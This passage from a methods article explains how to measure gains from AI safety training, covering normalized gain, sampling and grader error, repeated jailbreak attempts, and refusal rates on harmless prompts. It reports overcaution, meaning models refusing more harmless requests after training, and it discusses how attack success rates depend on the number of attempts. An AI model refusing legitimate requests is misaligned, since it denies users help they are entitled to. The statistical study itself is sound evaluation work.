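Lowering the maximum to 99% means that 4 of the 400 prompts are impossible to pass. A's headroom shrinks from 60 points to 59, which hardly matters, but C's shrinks from 4 points to 3. Under this maximum, C's training removed every failure it could have. The training may have been capable of more, but this test could not measure any further gain.

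HealthBench probably has a practical maximum of this kind. OpenAI believes the strongest models are approaching a "noise ceiling" on the main version, a level above which score differences mostly reflect flaws in the test. Astra scored 58.3 on it and Sol 57.0. The gain from Sol to Astra is a g of 0.03 measured against a maximum of 100, but it would be 0.43 if the real maximum were 60.

On the Consensus version, nine OpenAI models from GPT-5.1 Instant to Astra scored between 94.6 and 95.6, which suggests that the highest achievable score is not far above 95.6. OpenAI reports 94.6 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 95.5 for the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The normalized gain (g) from the first to the second is 0.17 if the highest achievable score is 100, and 0.64 if it is 96.

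Evaluators can estimate the maximum by reading the strongest models' remaining failures and counting those caused by flaws in the test. Under the Rasch model from item response theory, a more able model is more likely to pass any given prompt, so a prompt that the strongest models fail as often as the weakest may be faulty. If nobody has checked the failures, evaluators can report g for a range of plausible maximums. In that case, g would range from 0.50 to 0.51 for A and from 0.75 to 1.00 for C.

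## Few failures: sampling error and grader error at high baselines

C's normalized gain of 0.75 comes from a drop from 16 failures to 4. If C had failed one more prompt after training, its g would be 0.69, and if it had failed one fewer, 0.81. A single response changes C's g by 0.06 but A's by only 0.004, because A began with 240 failures. The number of failures varies by chance from one run to the next, and graders mislabel some responses, so a g calculated from a few failures can be far from the true value.

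### An interval for normalized gain

Since g is one minus the failure ratio q1/q0, evaluators can work out a range of plausible values for the ratio and convert it into a range for g. The logarithm of the ratio varies roughly normally from one test to the next. Its standard error, the typical size of that variation, is

SE = √((1 − q0)/(n·q0) + (1 − q1)/(n·q1))

Here n is the number of prompts in each run, and the formula treats the two runs as independent. Since n·q is the number of failures, each term is close to one divided by that number when failures are rare. For C the terms are 0.06 and 0.25, so most of the uncertainty comes from having only 4 failures after training.

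To get a 95% interval, the evaluator multiplies and divides the failure ratio by e^(1.96 × SE), then subtracts both results from 1.

| Model | Failures before and after | SE | g | 95% interval for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 to 120 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.41 to 0.58 |
| B | 80 to 40 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.29 to 0.65 |
| C | 16 to 4 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.26 to 0.92 |

C's interval contains A's, so the test doesn't establish that C's training removed a larger share of failures. If the two trainings were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 22% of comparisons. C's interval is also approximate, because the normal curve fits poorly with only 4 failures. An exact method gives an interval of 0.23 to 0.94.

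If C's lead is real, evaluators would need about 2,060 prompts in each run to have an 80% chance of confirming it. Measuring C's g as precisely as A's would take 16,400 prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) reached similar numbers for a safety test comparing two models. If one model fails 1% of the time and the other half as often, a test with 400 prompts has only an 18.7% chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance requires about 3,679 prompts per model, even when the evaluator tests only for an improvement.

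Published ratios often depend on a few failures. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave four models 538 plain Chinese queries on risky subjects and 8,877 versions disguised with jailbreak techniques. Qwen3.5 responded unsafely to 0.93% of the plain queries and 11.68% of the disguised ones, 12.6 times as often. But 0.93% of 538 is 5 responses, so the formula gives a range of about 5 to 30 for the ratio. Yang and colleagues advise caution with these ratios.

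The intervals are too narrow if prompts resemble one another. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model tends to pass or fail them together. Kaur recommends dividing the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 400 prompts give about as much information as 210 independent ones. C's interval would then run from about −0.12 to 0.94, which includes no gain.

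### When no failures remain

If C had passed all 400 prompts after training, its g would be 1, but calculating the standard error would require dividing by zero. Statisticians handle this case with the rule of three. A model with failure rate q passes n prompts in a row with probability (1 − q)^n, which drops to 5% when q is about 3/n. With zero failures in 400 prompts, we could therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.75%. If we take C's baseline failure rate of 4% as exact, g would be at least 0.81.

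Small tests give much weaker bounds. A perfect score on 65 prompts, the likely size of OpenAI's gore set, would be consistent with a true failure rate as high as 4.5%.

A perfect score is also weaker evidence of improvement when the baseline was already high. If a model fails 0.5% of the time and training changes nothing, it will still pass all 400 prompts in about 13% of runs. Its g will then be 1 if it failed at least one prompt in the run before training.

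Kaur concludes that clean results are informative about common failures but not rare ones. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 0.5% chance of passing all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used test, so a clean result is good evidence against that rate. But a model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59.4% chance of passing them all. A clean result also can't show that training halved such a low rate, because a model that fails 0.1% of the time is 77% as likely to get one as a model that fails 0.05% of the time.

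### Testing the same prompts before and after

Evaluators usually give a model the same prompts before and after training, so they can count the prompts whose result changed from fail to pass and those whose result changed from pass to fail. McNemar's test uses only these prompts, called discordant pairs. If the training had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely, so the test calculates how probable a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be.

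C's training might have repaired 12 prompts and broken none, or repaired all 16 and broken 4. Chance would produce a split as uneven as 12 to 0 about once in 2,000 tests, and one as uneven as 16 to 4 about once in 85. Either way, C's training clearly worked, but how well it worked is uncertain.

The standard error for paired runs is also simple:

SE = √((repaired + broken) / (failures before × failures after))

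If C's training repaired 12 prompts and broke none, the interval for g narrows to 0.42 to 0.89. If it repaired 16 and broke 4, the interval is 0.25 to 0.92, no narrower than for independent runs. If A's training broke no prompts, its interval narrows to 0.43 to 0.56. Even if training broke no prompts in either model, chance would produce a gap as large as C's lead over A about 11% of the time.

Pairing usually reduces the number of prompts needed by more than this when two models have similar scores. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) reanalyzed 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard and found that paired tests needed a median of 2.15 times fewer prompts than the usual unpaired formula. C's data allow a reduction by a factor of at most about 1.6, because at most 4 of its 16 initial failures can recur among its 4 final ones. Kotawala also warns that people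 who adapt the output of common sample-size calculators to paired data can easily plan for half the prompts they need.

Under McNemar's test, a model that starts with too few failures can't show a statistically significant gain. If a model starts with 5 failures and training fixes them all without causing new ones, chance would still produce a split that uneven 6.25% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. On 400 prompts, this rules out a significant gain for any model with a baseline refusal rate of 98.75% or higher, however good its training was.

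### Sampling each prompt more than once

A language model can answer the same prompt safely once and unsafely the next time. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance). Even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely next word, 5–12% of prompts did. Some of these changes came from the grader, which sometimes gives the same text different labels.

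Repeated sampling helps more when failures are spread across many prompts than when they are concentrated in a few. Suppose evaluators collect ten responses to each of C's 400 prompts before training and find 160 unsafe ones. If the same 16 prompts failed every time, the extra responses add no information about how C would handle new prompts. If every prompt had a 4% chance of failing on each response, the responses are as informative as single responses to 4,000 different prompts. The design effect covers the cases in between, with m now the number of responses per prompt. If the correlation between responses to the same prompt is 0.5, the 4,000 responses are about as informative as single responses to 730 different prompts. For the same amount of grading, new prompts are therefore usually more informative than more responses to old ones.

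Repeated sampling is more useful for paired tests. If a prompt failed once before training and passed once afterwards, training may have fixed the failure or the model may have answered differently by chance. Sampling several responses to each prompt before and after training can distinguish these explanations and reduce regression to the mean.

Reports need to specify whether they count prompts or responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which lists 4 harmful cases among 328 prompts, although Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt. In one of the four cases, only about half of the responses were a problem. Readers can't use the published numbers to calculate the share of harmful responses, which is what matters to users.

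### Why small baselines produce extreme values

The initial failure rate is the denominator of g, so when it is small, modest errors in measuring it cause large errors in g. Suppose a test category has 20 prompts, and a model's true pass rate there is 90% both before and after training. On average, it fails 2 prompts per test. In about 12% of cases it fails none before training, so g is undefined, and in about 20% g is −1 or lower, although the true pass rate did not change.

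Physics-education researchers have debated how serious this problem is. *Examination of quantitative methods for analyzing data from concept inventories* (Burkholder et al., 2020) argued that the normalized gains of classes approximately follow a Cauchy distribution, which is the distribution of the ratio of two independent, normally distributed quantities with mean zero. It looks like a bell curve, but extreme values are so common that it has no mean or standard deviation, and averaging more values doesn't make the result converge on a fixed number. The paper advised against comparing classes by g and recommended regression instead.

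Coletta replied in 2023 that their theoretical assumptions were unreasonable and that they offered very little data. The gains of 114 classes taught by six instructors followed a normal distribution, and two larger samples were roughly normal and looked nothing like a Cauchy distribution.

Coletta's data are convincing for physics classes, where the denominator is rarely close to zero. No class in Hake's survey started above 71%, so every class had at least 29 points to gain, far more than the likely error in a class average. A's denominator, its initial failure rate of 60%, is also about 24 standard errors above zero, but C's is only 4 and the 20-prompt category's is 1.5. Burkholder and colleagues' warning is therefore more relevant to safety tests than to the classes they wrote about, especially when evaluators compute g for many small categories.

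Even there, g doesn't strictly follow a Cauchy distribution, because the smallest possible denominator is one failure. The average exists, but a few categories can dominate it. Besides pooling the prompts, evaluators can show how the categories' gains are distributed. *Practitioner's guide to social network analysis* recommends looking at that distribution because an average can hide large changes. Most of the students in its study became either more anxious or less anxious about physics, but the average normalized change was less than 0.3%.

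### How grader errors change the gain

More prompts reduce sampling error, but they don't correct a grader that makes systematic mistakes. Let s be the share of unsafe responses that the grader catches and f the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. The failure rate it reports is

observed q = s·q + f·(1 − q)

Suppose the grader catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. Before C's training, the grader flags about 22 of the 400 responses, of which 14 are unsafe. After training, it flags about 12, of which 4 are unsafe. C's observed g is therefore 0.48, while its true g is 0.75. A's observed g is also 0.48, close to its true value of 0.50, so C's lead over A disappears.

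The effect on any model follows from the formula above:

observed g = true g × q0 / (q0 + f/(s − f))

If the grader never flags safe responses, f is 0 and the observed g is correct even if the grader misses many unsafe ones, because it misses the same share before and after training. False flags distort g much more, because they add a nearly constant number of apparent failures to both runs. That number is small compared with A's 240 failures but larger than C's 4.

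Tests of real graders on jailbreak attempts have found error rates at least this high. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared its automated grader with human labels on 600 responses. The grader missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses. Yang and colleagues tested seven graders on 35,508 responses to their disguised queries. The graders missed between 36% and 77% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged between 3% and 69% of safe ones. The grader in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones.

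This table shows the g that graders with these error rates would report for A and C.

| Grader | Unsafe responses missed | Safe responses flagged | A (true g 0.50) | C (true g 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 10% | 2% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | 23.6% | 2.3% | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| WildGuard, tested by Yang and colleagues | 76.9% | 3.1% | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, tested by Yang and colleagues | 36.5% | 12.4% | 0.36 | 0.11 |
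| Maple and colleagues | 16.4% | 37.9% | 0.21 | 0.03 |

With every real grader in the table, C appears to have gained less than A. These are probably worst cases, because responses to jailbreaks are harder to grade than plain refusals. Most of the graders that Yang and colleagues tested disagreed with the reference labels much less often on the undisguised queries.

### Correcting for grader error

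If evaluators know the grader's error rates, they can work backwards to the true failure rate:

q = (observed q − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to language-model graders. Evaluators estimate s and f from a calibration set, a sample of responses that people have also labeled. The correction converts C's observed rates of 5.52% and 2.88% back to the true rates of 4% and 1%.

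For normalized gain, s cancels out, and only the false-flag rate is needed:

g = (observed q0 − observed q1) / (observed q0 − f)

This is the same as setting the highest achievable pass rate to 1 − f, since the grader would still wrongly fail a fraction f of a perfect model's responses.

Any error in the estimate of f carries over into the corrected g. If people labeled 200 safe responses and the grader had wrongly flagged 4 of them, the estimate of f would be 2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 5%. C's corrected g would be 0.53 if f were 0.5% and 1 if f were 2.88%. Above 2.88%, its corrected failure rate after training would be negative. A's corrected g would stay between 0.49 and 0.53 over the same interval. Lee and colleagues give an interval that includes the calibration error, and their formula implies that at a 99% pass rate nearly all the labeling effort should go to safe responses.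 Estimating an f of 2% to within 0.4 points would take about 4,700 labeled safe responses.

Evaluators often replace a negative corrected rate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this when it applied the correction to a model that compared scientists' reviews, setting the rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below the model's false-positive rate of 3.2%. On a safety test, the same rule would give a g of 1 to any model whose observed failure rate was below the grader's false-flag rate.

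The correction also can't find failures that the grader never flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with transaction-handling AI agents in which the grader flagged nothing but people found 23 defects. The rule of three has the same weakness. Zero flagged failures in 400 prompts implies a true failure rate below 0.75% only if the grader catches every unsafe response. If it catches a fifth of them, the limit is about 3.7%.

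Error rates measured on one set of responses may not apply to another. Maple and colleagues estimated their grader's errors on jailbreak responses from 12 systems and found a false-flag rate of 37.9%. Across the benchmark, the grader flagged only 11.08% of responses to ordinary harmful prompts and 18.65% of responses to jailbreaks. Both are below 37.9%, so correcting for the estimated errors would make both failure rates negative. The grader's false-flag rate must have been lower on the benchmark than on the calibration set.

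Lee and colleagues showed that one calibration set can be used for different tests if the grader's errors depend only on whether a response is truly right or wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether this condition holds across models, using questions from a general knowledge exam. It failed badly on biology questions, where one grader's s − f was 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on another's. In one comparison, sharing a calibration set made the better model look worse, and the interval excluded the true value. Fiedler therefore recommends checking the grader separately on each model, which removes much of the saving in labels.

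*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety graders with 6,642 human labels and found that the graders' accuracy varied with the model, the type of attack and the subject. On average they did only slightly better than chance. But people labeled only responses that another grader had flagged as harmful. This left out the easy refusals, so the graders would do better on a test that included them.

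The same paper corrects reported failure rates by multiplying them by the grader's precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly unsafe. This works only if evaluators measure precision separately before and after training. For C, the hypothetical grader's precision falls from 65% before training to 31% afterwards, although its error rates stay the same. Multiplying both failure rates by the same precision would leave C's g at 0.48.

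Training can also change the grader's error rates by changing how a model writes. Suppose C learns to give safe general answers instead of refusing, and the false-flag rate rises from 2% to 4% because the grader mistakes some of these answers for unsafe ones. C's observed g would then fall to 0.12.

Given these problems, *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within assigned boundaries, keeps the uncorrected rate in its main results and reports the corrected rate as a check. For a model near the ceiling, it is simpler to have people read every flagged response. The hypothetical grader flags only about 34 of C's responses across both runs. Removing the false flags would bring C's expected g back to 0.75 if the grader misses the same share of unsafe responses before and after training.

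## Whether the pass rate measures the same thing in each model

A measure of gain can adjust for one model starting at 40% and another at 80%, but no formula can make their gains comparable unless both percentages measure the same quantity. They may not, even when two models have the same baseline.

Two more invented models, D and E, are tested on 300 requests for dangerous help and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. D fails 20 of the dangerous requests and all 100 of the copyright requests. E fails 100 of the dangerous requests and 20 of the copyright requests. Both have a baseline pass rate of 70%. The same training then halves each model's failures on dangerous requests and leaves its copyright failures unchanged.

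| Model | Dangerous help, failures | Copyright, failures | Pass rate | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 20 to 10 | 100 to 100 | 70% to 72.5% | 0.08 |
| E | 100 to 50 | 20 to 20 | 70% to 82.5% | 0.42 |

The training worked equally well on both models, but E's normalized gain is five times D's. Every other measure also favors E, because the baselines are equal and E finished higher. Correcting the comparison requires the split between the two kinds of request, which the overall pass rates don't include.

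### The audit of HELM Safety

HELM Safety, a public leaderboard hosted at Stanford, runs five safety tests on many models and averages the results. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined whether its scores measure a single attribute they call harmful refusal, a model's tendency to decline dangerous or policy-violating requests. They used 81 models' results on the four tests that might plausibly measure it.

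Three of the four tests were saturated, with mean pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94. Only HarmBench, with a mean of 0.67, separated the models. Stewart and colleagues analyzed 398 of its 400 prompts. Of these, 199 are direct harmful requests, 99 place a request in a longer context, and 100 ask for copyrighted text. A response passed only if two language-model graders both gave it the top mark.

If the score reflects a single attribute, one ability value per model should predict which prompts that model passes. Stewart and colleagues tested this by hiding a fifth of the responses, fitting equations from item response theory to the rest, and predicting the hidden ones. They repeated this with five random splits and scored the predictions by log-loss, which is lower when an equation gives a higher probability to the actual outcome.

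| Abilities estimated for each model | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One, in the best-performing version | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three, one for each type of prompt | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven, one for each subject | 0.255 | 77% |

Three abilities predicted better than one in all five splits. The fair comparison is with 0.322, because some single-ability equations did much worse for reasons that may have little to do with safety. One had a log-loss of 0.470 while a simpler equation reached 0.330, which suggests that the first fitted the data badly.

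The abilities for direct and contextual requests were closely related, with a correlation of 0.79. The copyright ability was less closely related to the other two, at 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on what a model memorized in training, not on whether it judges the request harmful. When they removed the copyright prompts, separate abilities for direct and contextual requests still predicted better than a single ability in every split, but only slightly (0.278 against 0.293).

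Stewart and colleagues also compared developers. If HarmBench measured one attribute, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same overall ability should be equally likely to pass any given prompt. They sorted 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three bands of ability and compared the two groups within each band. The groups' pass rates differed by more than chance would explain on 13 prompts. When they matched the models on ability within each type of prompt, only 1 such prompt remained. A second statistical check found 17 such prompts at first and 2 after the closer matching.

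Much of the apparent difference between the developers may therefore come from pooling dissimilar prompts. Stewart and colleagues do not claim more, because the closer matching estimates ability from the same prompts it tests and so can hide a real difference between developers. The 81 models are also not a random sample, and models from one developer are not independent cases. Two language models and a strict threshold determined the pass marks, and the researchers did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's own grader. They examined one test in one release, and they conclude that one dimension is too few but do not settle how many there are.

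The audit shows that two models with the same HarmBench baseline can have different mixtures of failures, as D and E do. An evaluator can avoid this problem by calculating the gain separately for each type of prompt, though each calculation then includes fewer failures. The audit compared finished models, so it doesn't show that safety training changes the three abilities by different amounts.

### When two failure rates are comparable

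Testers who try to make a model misbehave report an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals they achieved. Developers use this rate to claim that one model is safer than another or that a training method worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions that together make such comparisons meaningful.

They call one condition conceptual coherence, which requires the quantities behind the two rates to be worth comparing. For example, comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate would be misleading, however large the trials. The other condition, measurement validity, requires each rate to measure its own quantity accurately. Using more prompts reduces chance variation but does not fix a failure of either condition, because both concern what the evaluator measured.

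Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that evaluators define what they are measuring by specifying what counts as a failure, which range of requests the test represents, and the test conditions, including the model's settings. Two baselines can differ in any of these. For example, one may describe a model alone and another a model plus a filter. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on requests about protein design and on 15 prompts that any safe model should refuse. Four Claude models refused all 15 every time, but all of those refusals came from a content filter in Anthropic's service. That 100% doesn't show what the models would have done without the filter, and training the models further couldn't raise it.

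Chouldechova and colleagues found a validity problem in a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, some of which were not clearly harmful. Models complied with 31% to 52% of the prompts without any jailbreak. One prompt asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. The researchers judged that answering one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. When a test includes such prompts, training a model to refuse ordinary questions counts as a safety gain.

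Grader errors that differ between models also violate this condition. In an example from the same paper, two models that each fail half the time appear to fail 46% and 60% of the time, although the grader is 80% accurate on both.

### How many attempts the rate allows

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. For each request, the study collected 392 responses using its own method and judged the most promising one, but it collected only one response using the older method. The 89% estimates how often a model fails at least once in 392 attempts, and the 31% estimates how often it fails in one.

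If each attempt fails independently with probability q, the chance of at least one failure in K attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^K

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a 1% chance of an unsafe response per attempt becomes about a 60% chance of at least one over 90 attempts, although the model is no less safe on each attempt. Normalized gain (g) also changes with the number of attempts. This table shows g for the three invented models when a prompt passes only if every attempt is safe.

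| Attempts per prompt | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| 90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.39 |

Models A and B have the same gain when each prompt is attempted once, but with ten attempts B's gain is about nine times A's. With 90 attempts, neither model shows any gain, because both fail nearly every prompt at least once before and after training. An evaluator who took A's baseline from a one-attempt test and its final score from a ten-attempt test would see the failure rate rise from 60% to 97% and conclude that training made the model worse.

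The table assumes that every prompt is equally likely to fail. If the same prompts always failed and the rest never did, extra attempts would change nothing and g would stay at 0.50 for A. Chouldechova and colleagues tested an open model under 49 sampling settings, and the one-attempt failure rate stayed near 20% under most of them. The share of prompts with at least one failure in 49 responses varied much more, because some settings spread the failures over more prompts.

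Nguyen and colleagues measured how the number of attempts changes the pass rate of Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. When the model responded once to each of 50 harmful requests, none of three graders found a failure. When it responded 100 times to each unchanged request, a grader that checked whether answers were specific and convincing found at least one failure on half of the requests. The pass rate was therefore 100% with one attempt per request and 50% with 100 attempts.

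Part of that drop could be grader error, which also becomes more likely with more attempts. A grader that wrongly flags 2% of safe responses has an 87% chance of flagging at least one of 100 safe responses. A grader that only looked for refusal phrases counted failures on all 50 requests, partly because it treated incoherent text as compliance. The researchers read the answers informally and estimated failures on about 42% of requests, so most of the drop to 50% appears to be real.

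### Refusing more without telling requests apart

Because a test of harmful prompts alone can't reveal over-refusal, evaluators also need the model's refusal rate on harmless prompts, usually ones that sound dangerous. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise, combines the two rates into one number, d′ (read "d-prime"):

d′ = z(refusal rate on harmful prompts) − z(refusal rate on harmless prompts)

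Here z converts a rate to a point on a normal curve, as in the probit shift. A d′ of 0 means the model refuses harmful and harmless prompts equally often, and a higher value means it separates them better.

Suppose all of A's passes are refusals, so its refusal rate on harmful prompts rises from 40% to 70%. Suppose also that its refusal rate on harmless prompts rises from 2% to 15%. Before training, d′ is −0.25 − (−2.05), or 1.80. After training, it is 0.52 − (−1.04), or 1.56, so A refuses more often but is worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

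Here a prompt's hidden score is how strongly the model leans toward refusing it, and d′ is the distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts, in standard deviations. If training had only lowered A's refusal threshold, d′ would have stayed at 1.80 and refusals of harmless prompts would have risen to about 10%. They rose to 15%, so the training also moved the two groups' scores closer together.

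The criterion c measures the threshold. It is minus the average of the two z values, so it is lower when a model is more willing to refuse. A's fell from 1.15 to 0.26. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) used d′ and c to study 13 models under different system prompts. The average c was 0.51 with vague prompts, 0.44 with explicit prompts, and 0.36 with explicit prompts that included a rule for uncertain cases. The average d′ values were 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41, which are statistically indistinguishable. For a model with these average values, switching from the vague prompts to the ones with the rule would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 75% to 80%, and refusals of harmless ones from 4.6% to 5.8%. A developer who measured only refusals of harmful requests could credit safety training with a gain that came from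 rewriting the system prompt.

Safety training can change d′ as well as the threshold. Zbib and colleagues published both refusal rates for their five Arabic-capable models, so d′ can be computed before and after training.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | g | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 86.2% to 92.3% | 19.4% to 16.5% | 0.44 | 1.95 to 2.40 |
| Fanar | 74.7% to 90.0% | 28.8% to 14.0% | 0.60 | 1.22 to 2.36 |
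| Llama | 79.6% to 92.8% | 10.6% to 22.0% | 0.65 | 2.08 to 2.23 |
| Qwen 3B | 71.1% to 92.8% | 9.5% to 22.6% | 0.75 | 1.87 to 2.21 |
| Qwen 7B | 69.9% to 92.4% | 8.3% to 18.6% | 0.75 | 1.91 to 2.33 |

The two Qwen models have the highest g, but Fanar's discrimination (d′) improved by far the most. ALLaM has the lowest g and the second-largest rise in d′. Fanar and ALLaM became less likely to refuse harmless prompts, while the other three models roughly doubled their refusals of them. These results come from training that mixed refusals with helpful answers. When Zbib and colleagues trained on refusals alone, all five models refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within 30 training steps, while their refusals of harmful prompts approached 100%.

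Evaluators can't infer how often a model refuses harmless prompts from how safely it responds to toxic ones, so they have to test both. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it responded unsafely to toxic ones. Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B both responded safely to more than 99.6% of toxic prompts, but Llama refused 11.1% of harmless prompts and Qwen refused 0.8%. Airavata, a model developed for India, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still responded unsafely to 11.7% of toxic ones.

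If a model improves on both unsafe and harmless prompts, no formula is necessary. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. The formula matters when a model improves on one kind of prompt and gets worse on the other. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, tested as a coding agent, refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

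In mixed cases, whether training counts as an improvement can depend on the formula. Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J, the refusal rate on risky prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. By this measure, Grok 4.20 discriminated best of the 19 models, although it ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. But A's training would count as a success by J, which rises from 0.38 to 0.55, even though d′ falls. J gives a percentage point the same weight everywhere on the scale, while d′ gives more weight to a point near 0% or 100%. Neither measure includes how many harmless requests a model receives. A general chatbot receives far more harmless requests than harmful ones, so refusing 13 more of every 100 harmless requests could be a serious drawback.

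d′ also assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless prompts are equally spread out, and it depends on how difficult the prompts are. Gupta and Tanwisuth's estimates changed when they switched to a different subset of prompts. A d′ measured against ordinary questions will be higher than one measured against questions that sound dangerous, so evaluators can compare two models' values only if they used the same prompts.

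### How harmful the remaining failures are

Like the pass rate, normalized gain does not account for how severe each failure is. If 12 of C's 16 initial failures were mildly unsafe and 4 were dangerous, and training fixed all of the mild ones but none of the dangerous ones, g would be 0.75 overall and 0 for the dangerous failures.

Yuan and colleagues measured severity when they compared refusal training with safe completion, the newer method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Human reviewers rated responses to prompts about illicit behavior from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), and the researchers counted 2 and 3 as passes. The refusal-trained model is the baseline for g in this table.

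| Comparison | Pass rate with refusal training | Pass rate with safe completion | g | Reduction in responses rated 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions of one model, alike except for the method | 87% | 90% | 0.23 | 33% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 0.33 | 50% |

The newer method reduced clearly unsafe responses by more than it reduced failures overall. Rounding can't explain this, since the unrounded g could be at most about 0.30 in the first comparison and 0.39 in the second. The first comparison is better evidence about the method than the second.

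A model's pass rate can fall while its failures become less severe. On openly malicious requests for illicit help, the safe-completion version of the model failed slightly more often than the refusal-trained one, but Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many mild failures someone would accept to avoid a serious one.

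### Whether refusal is still the right pass criterion

Refusal is easy to measure, and it was a reasonable criterion when developers trained models either to comply fully or to decline. Yuan and colleagues argue that this kind of training makes models judge how a request sounds instead of what the answer would enable. They gave o3 two requests for the same hazardous technical details. The model fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

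Responses between refusing and complying are also common. In Weidener and colleagues' tests, half of the 18 leading models often answered risky biology prompts with caveats and omissions. Some of these answers may be safe and others harmful despite a disclaimer, but a refusal rate counts both as compliance. The jailbreak benchmark by Maple and colleagues therefore uses refusal only as an intermediate signal. It scores each response separately for legitimizing the harmful request and for enabling it, and a clear refusal scores 0 on both.

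For models trained to give safe partial answers, refusal is the wrong criterion on harmful prompts, because successful training can lower the refusal rate. On harmless prompts, refusals still count as failures, but so do vague, useless answers. Yuan and colleagues addressed this by also rating how helpful each safe response was.

A change of criterion between two tests can create a gain of its own. Suppose that safe-completion training changed B's responses to harmful prompts like this:

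| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 80% | 60% |
| Answers safely without refusing | 5% | 30% |
| Answers unsafely | 15% | 10% |

If only refusals count as passes, model B's pass rate falls from 80% to 60%, giving a g of −1. If every safe response counts, it rises from 85% to 90%, giving a g of 0.33. An evaluator who takes the baseline from an old report of refusal rates and the final score from a new report of safe responses will calculate a rise from 80% to 90% and a g of 0.50, which is wrong under either criterion.

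## Study designs that equalize or adjust for the baseline

Two models may start from different baselines even when their pass rates measure the same thing. Researchers who control the training can avoid much of this problem by applying two methods to copies of one model. The baselines are then equal, and every measure of gain ranks the methods the same way, because each measure rises with the final pass rate.

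### Starting every model from a low baseline

Researchers can compare methods on several models by starting every model from a low pass rate. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) did this to test whether models learn safety better from easy examples first. The study used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt and makes the safe one more likely. Standard DPO takes these pairs in random order, while the study's version, Staged-Competence, sorts them from easy to hard and trains in three stages. A pair is easy if the model's own answer to the prompt is already closer to the safe response than to the unsafe one.

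The study compared Staged-Competence with standard DPO on versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B that no longer had their original safety training. Both methods used the same data and, with one small exception, the same number of training steps. The table shows the average failure rate on three tests of harmful prompts (SORRY-Bench, AdvBench and HEx-PHI), and each result is an average over three runs. The last column is the normalized gain of Staged-Competence over standard DPO.

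| Model | Before training | Standard DPO | Staged-Competence | g over standard DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 92.2% | 22.2% | 13.9% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.7% | 38.1% | 13.3% | 0.65 |
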